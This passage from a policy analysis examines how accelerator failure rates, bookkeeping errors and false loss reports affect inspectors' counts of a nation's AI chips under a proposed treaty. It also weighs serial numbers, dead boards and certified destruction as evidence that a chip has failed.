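More data would shrink these ranges quickly. Measuring a rate of 0.4% a year to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 failures ((1.96 ÷ 0.1)²), or 96,000 GPU-years. An operator with 100,000 GPUs collects that much data in a year, and all the GPUs in this example country generate it in five weeks. The largest operators probably already know their replacement rates to that precision.

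Even a precise failure rate would apply only to the hardware and period in which it was measured. If a tenth of the country's accelerators contained a part as unreliable as Titan's resistor, and half of those accelerators failed, the country would lose another 50,000. That is three times the expected loss at 0.4%, and no one could have predicted it from the earlier data.

### When purchases double every year

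Few countries with a million accelerators bought them all at once. Suppose this one bought them over four years and doubled its purchases each year, from 66,667 to 133,333, 266,667 and finally 533,333. If each year's purchases arrived in the middle of the year, the four batches are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years old at the end of the fourth year, and the mean age of the chips is 1.23 years.

At low failure rates, the share of accelerators lost is roughly the annual failure rate multiplied by the mean age of all accelerators bought. With a 0.4% annual rate and a mean age of 1.23 years, the loss is 0.49%, or about 4,900 accelerators.

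| Annual rate | One million bought at the start | One million bought in doubling lots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | 16,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.8% | 32,000 | 9,800 |
| 3% | 115,000 | 36,000 |
| 6.1% | 223,000 | 73,000 |

The growing fleet loses about a third as many because more than half of its accelerators are six months old. If purchases keep doubling, the mean age never rises above 1.5 years.

Doubling is a reasonable assumption for an illustration. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, although part of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more chips.

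Growth doesn't reduce early failures in the same way. If 1% of new accelerators fail in their first month, a country that buys a million loses 10,000, whether it bought them four years ago or mostly last year.

The advantage of a young fleet also disappears once purchases stop, as a treaty might require. If production froze at the end of the fourth year, the country would lose about 4,000 accelerators in the fifth year at 0.4%, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined. Wear could then raise the rate as the fleet aged.

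### What published chip counts assume

Epoch AI has published the most explicit assumption about attrition. Its estimate of installed Nvidia computing power subtracts failed GPUs by assuming that lifespans are normally distributed with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It chose five years as a midpoint between two values for mean time between failures (MTBF), 2.9 years from a study of Titan and about nine years from the 268 GPU-related interruptions in the Llama 3 run.

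Epoch AI calls both figures lower bounds on chip lifespan, because many of the failures weren't fatal. Yet it uses their midpoint, which is also a lower bound, as its central estimate.

To test how much this matters, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with means of three and nine years. Applied to the country with a million accelerators, the three assumptions give very different losses:

| Mean lifespan | Lost if all bought at the start (calculated) | Lost if bought in doubling lots (calculated) |
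| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 748,000 | 159,000 |
| 5 years | 252,000 | 20,000 |
| 9 years | 430 | 9 |

The assumed shape of the failure distribution has an equally large effect. Based on the same 268 interruptions, a normal distribution around nine years gives only 430 failures among the million by age four, while a constant failure rate with the same nine-year MTBF gives 359,000 (1 − e^(−4 ÷ 9) of the million).

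Delta's records give a rough check on the five-year assumption. If Delta's 448 A100s were new when observation began, the assumption implies that about 20 would have died within 895 days. Delta's operators replaced four, and doubling that to allow for light use gives eight, still far fewer than 20.

Epoch AI's main result, a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, was the same with all three lifespans. The total rose from 3 × 10²¹ operations per second with a mean lifespan of three years to 4 × 10²¹ with a mean of nine. Epoch AI describes these results as highly similar, which is fair for a study of growth. But the difference matters to an inspector, because it is about a million H100s' worth of computing power. Both totals are rounded so heavily that the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to two million H100s' worth.

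Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold since 2022, does not explicitly adjust for retired chips. Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on the total because sales have grown so fast. Its methodology gives a typical lifespan of three to six years as grounds for leaving out chips sold before 2022.

Ignoring attrition is reasonable when sales are so uncertain. In most of the database's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower, so an estimate of one million chips would have a range of roughly 700,000 to 1.4 million. In the growing fleet, raising the failure rate from 0.4% to 6.1% changes the count by 68,000 chips, about a tenth of the width of that range.

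Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Attrition becomes a main source of uncertainty only after a government or treaty body has good records of production and trade.

News reports sometimes use much higher failure rates. A Space Daily story on AI chip lifespans attributes an annual failure rate of 9% to Meta's Llama study. That number probably comes from adding the "Faulty GPU" and HBM interruptions and dividing by GPU-years ((148 + 72) ÷ 2,424 = 9.1%). If that were the rate of permanent failure, 314,000 of the million accelerators would be dead after four years. A government that wanted to exaggerate its losses could cite the 9% figure.

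### Honest mistakes in the books

Even if everyone knew the true failure rate, bookkeeping errors could change U, the number of chips unaccounted for, by as much as real failures do.

When a GPU fails under warranty, the operator may send it to a vendor abroad, which ships a new one. If a clerk records the new GPU as an addition but leaves the old one on the books, the books show one GPU too many, and U rises by one. If this happened with every replacement in a fleet that stayed at one million GPUs, and 0.4% were replaced each year, U would reach 16,000 after four years. The country would appear to have hidden enough GPUs for a whole training cluster, even though it had hidden none.

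An unrecorded repair of a GPU listed as scrapped lowers U by one, so 5,000 unrecorded repairs would cancel out 5,000 hidden chips and leave U at zero. An inspector therefore has to compare individual serial numbers, not just totals.

Outside analysts can make a similar mistake if they subtract every failed GPU from a shipment estimate based on revenue. Epoch AI, for example, estimates Nvidia's shipments mainly by dividing revenue by price, which leaves out free warranty replacements. Subtracting the failed GPUs without adding their replacements makes the count too low.

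Second-hand sales can cause double counting too. Epoch AI finds it harder to track clusters that shut down than clusters that open, so a GPU sold from one data centre to another may be counted at both. It estimates that if GPUs are resold after three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total (1 ÷ 2.3³). For a stock of one million, that limit is about 83,000 chips, far more than the growing fleet would lose at Delta's replacement rates.

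Counts can also be wrong because "chip" has several meanings. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced six million Blackwell GPUs in 2025, but according to Epoch AI he was counting dies, so there were three million packages. A GB200 "superchip" combines two of these packages with a CPU. An operator that loses one superchip could therefore report one, two or four lost chips.

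Returned baseboards cause the same problem if the operator enters all eight GPUs on each one as lost.

The count also depends on whether inspectors include accelerators that exist but aren't running. Cui and colleagues report that about 0.6% of Delta's A100 nodes and 0.7% of its H100 nodes were out of service on an average day. In a national stock of one million accelerators, that would be 6,000 to 7,000, more than the number replaced in a year at a rate of 0.4%. Cui and colleagues also estimate that operators would need 5% extra capacity to keep large jobs available 99.9% of the time. That could mean another 50,000 spare accelerators, which a proper count has to include.

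The largest error may come from reporting retired chips as failed. The oldest lot in the growing fleet contains 66,667 accelerators. If their owners replace them with faster ones and register the old ones as failed, recorded attrition rises by four clusters' worth of chips, most of which still work.

### Hiding chips behind a plausible rate

A dishonest government can use the same uncertainty to hide accelerators. Suppose the true annual rate of permanent failure is 0.4% and the government reports 0.8%. After four years it has declared 31,600 accelerators lost, but 15,700 of them still work and are at a hidden site.

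Comparing the declared rate with published ones wouldn't show that it was false. A rate of 0.8% matches the rate for Delta's H100s and is within the 95% interval for its A100s. If the government instead declared 2.97% a year, the top of the H100 interval, it could hide 97,700 accelerators, or six clusters.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes investigating large losses, but the false losses needn't trigger an investigation. If the government divided its 15,700 false losses among 100 operators, each would report about 39 extra failures a year, on top of a similar number of real ones.

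An inspector could look for patterns instead. Real failures tend to cluster in hot parts of a room, in bad production batches and in a few troublesome servers. A site with 10,000 GPUs and a true annual failure rate of 0.8% would lose 80 a year on average, and chance alone would usually move that number by about nine. If every site of that size reported between 79 and 81 losses, the inspector should be suspicious. But a careful government could avoid suspicion by copying the pattern of its real failures and adding a false loss beside each one.

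Declaring false losses could also help a government get more chips. The draft treaty lets its governing council cap the production of AI chips, but the cap is supposed to leave room for replacing ageing ones. If the council sets the cap according to reported failures, a government can keep the chip it falsely reported as failed and ask for a new one.

Whether 15,700 hidden accelerators would matter depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes for its calculations that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. The hidden stock exceeds the low end of that range. The draft treaty is much stricter, since it bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By the treaty's estimates, one H100 would take 11,691 days to reach that limit, so 15,700 of them would take about 18 hours.

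In the growing fleet, the same lie hides only 4,900 accelerators. That is below Baker's range but would still be enough for one of the large training runs Shavit projected in 2023, which needs 4,030 H100s running at full speed for a year.

An inspector could set a fixed allowance for attrition and question only the losses above it, but the allowance may be too low or too high. In the growing fleet, if the allowance is 0.4% and the true rate is 0.8%, an honest government has to explain 4,900 real losses. If the two rates are reversed, a dishonest government can hide 4,900 accelerators without being questioned.

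### Evidence that a chip has failed

Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by asking for evidence of each failure instead of judging the overall rate. If a country declares 32,000 losses and can prove 28,000 of them, only 4,000 remain in doubt, whatever the true failure rate is.

| Evidence | What it proves | How a government could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | Which accelerator the operator is reporting, and that nobody has reported it before | Put a dead chip's markings on a different chip, or report a number with no chip behind it |
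| Vendor's return record | A second company received the unit | Return a healthy unit, or control the vendor |
| Error log | The GPU reported a fault at a certain time | Edit the log, or pick a healthy GPU with a real fault in its past |
| Dead board | The accelerator exists and doesn't run today | Disable a healthy board in a way that a workshop can reverse |
| Destruction certificate | A witness saw a chip destroyed | Substitute a less valuable chip, or bribe the witness |

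Every other kind of evidence depends on serial numbers, because without them an operator could show inspectors the same dead board twice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, proposes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, and considers it feasible in the near term. The draft treaty would have governments submit a register within 120 days, including serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days.

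Dead chips are harder to identify than working ones. Shavit points out that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically or physically. If the GPU won't start, the inspector can read only the physical marking. That marking needs to be on the package itself, because a sticker would be easy to move.

A vendor's records are most useful when the vendor has no reason to help the government lie. A foreign manufacturer that tests each returned GPU and records its serial number is a good source, unlike a state-owned company that makes, sells and repairs its own accelerators. Vendor records also become scarcer once warranties expire, just when an ageing fleet may begin to fail more often.

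Error logs don't prove that a GPU has died. Delta's A100s averaged 33 critical errors each during the observation period (14,821 ÷ 448), and its H100s averaged three each (1,821 ÷ 608), so many healthy GPUs must have real errors in their logs. A government could report one of these GPUs as dead and support the claim with a genuine log. A GPU can also die without logging any error. Logs are better for checking details, such as whether a GPU was still running jobs a week after its reported failure.

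### Looking at the dead boards

An inspector who sees a board can be sure that it isn't in a hidden data centre that day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so a pile of them on a table is clearly not in use. But unused chips may still work. To find out whether a board is dead, the inspector would have to install it in a working server and test it, and even then a good GPU could fail the test because the board is missing a power component.

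The test can also be wrong in the other direction, because a GPU with a silent defect may pass even though its owner had good reason to remove it.

Checking every board would take time, but a random sample can catch widespread cheating. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check, which also works for boards:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)

Here N is the number of boards the government presents as dead, M is the number of those that are false, and p is the desired chance of finding at least one false board. Suppose a government presents 8,000 boards in a year and half are false. An inspector needs to test four boards for a 90% chance of finding a false one. If the test recognises a false board only one time in ten, the inspector needs to test 45. If the test always works but only 100 of 4,100 boards are false, the inspector needs to test 94.

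This makes presenting false boards a poor strategy. A government would do better to claim that the boards no longer exist, perhaps because an operator threw them away or a fire destroyed them. Sampling works only if the rules require a board for every chip counted as lost.

A government might also buy dead boards from elsewhere and present them as its own. The draft treaty suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply to certify their destruction and prevent anyone from repairing them. That would remove useful parts from the repair trade but also create a market in dead chips. Inspectors would have to check that each serial number was already on the country's register when the chip failed.

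### Destroying the chip

Certified destruction has a major advantage over the other kinds of evidence because the inspector doesn't need to know whether the chip was really broken. A government that destroys a healthy accelerator to support a false report loses that accelerator. The inspector only has to confirm that it is the right chip and that nobody can use it again.

The weak point is the time just before chips are destroyed. Baker considers a government that reports chips as melted but secretly moves them out of the destruction facility. He suggests that inspectors watch the destruction in person and leave cameras running when they are away. The draft treaty would also ban the sale of salvaged parts without permission, since workshops could use those parts to restore other chips.

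The work looks manageable at Delta's replacement rates. At 0.4% a year, a country with a million accelerators would have about 4,000 to destroy annually. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so four inspectors could handle them. At 6.1%, the country would have 61,000 chips to destroy, which 61 inspectors could check. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 active inspectors worldwide in 2021.

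Owners would lose some chips that a vendor could have repaired. Huang's sales figures, as reported by Epoch AI, imply an average price of about $25,000 for an H100 or H200. If half of the 4,000 were repairable, owners would destroy up to $50 million of repairable chips a year, from a fleet that cost $25 billion. The real loss would be smaller, because used GPUs sell for less than new ones and repairs cost money.

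Baker alternatively suggests storing chips for a set period before destroying them, so that they are obsolete or unusable by the time anyone could steal them. Chips may not become obsolete quickly enough for this to work. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips still provides close to half of all installed Nvidia computing power about four years after its introduction. With a four-year storage period and 4,000 failures a year, the store would eventually hold 16,000 boards. If many of them still worked or were easy to repair, inspectors would have to guard enough hardware to build a training cluster.

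### Chips that died before anyone was counting

None of this evidence helps much with accelerators that failed before an agreement began, because their owners may have thrown them away, returned them to a vendor that kept poor records, or sold them for parts. An inspector has to calculate the country's opening stock, B, as past purchases minus past losses, and must use an estimated failure rate to work out those losses.

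Delta's two rates imply that the growing fleet has already lost 4,900 or 9,800 accelerators. If the country can document 3,000 of those losses through vendor returns, the inspector still has to decide whether to believe that the other 1,900 or 6,800 missing accelerators failed. A physical count on the first day can't settle this, because it leaves out both the dead chips and any the government has already hidden.
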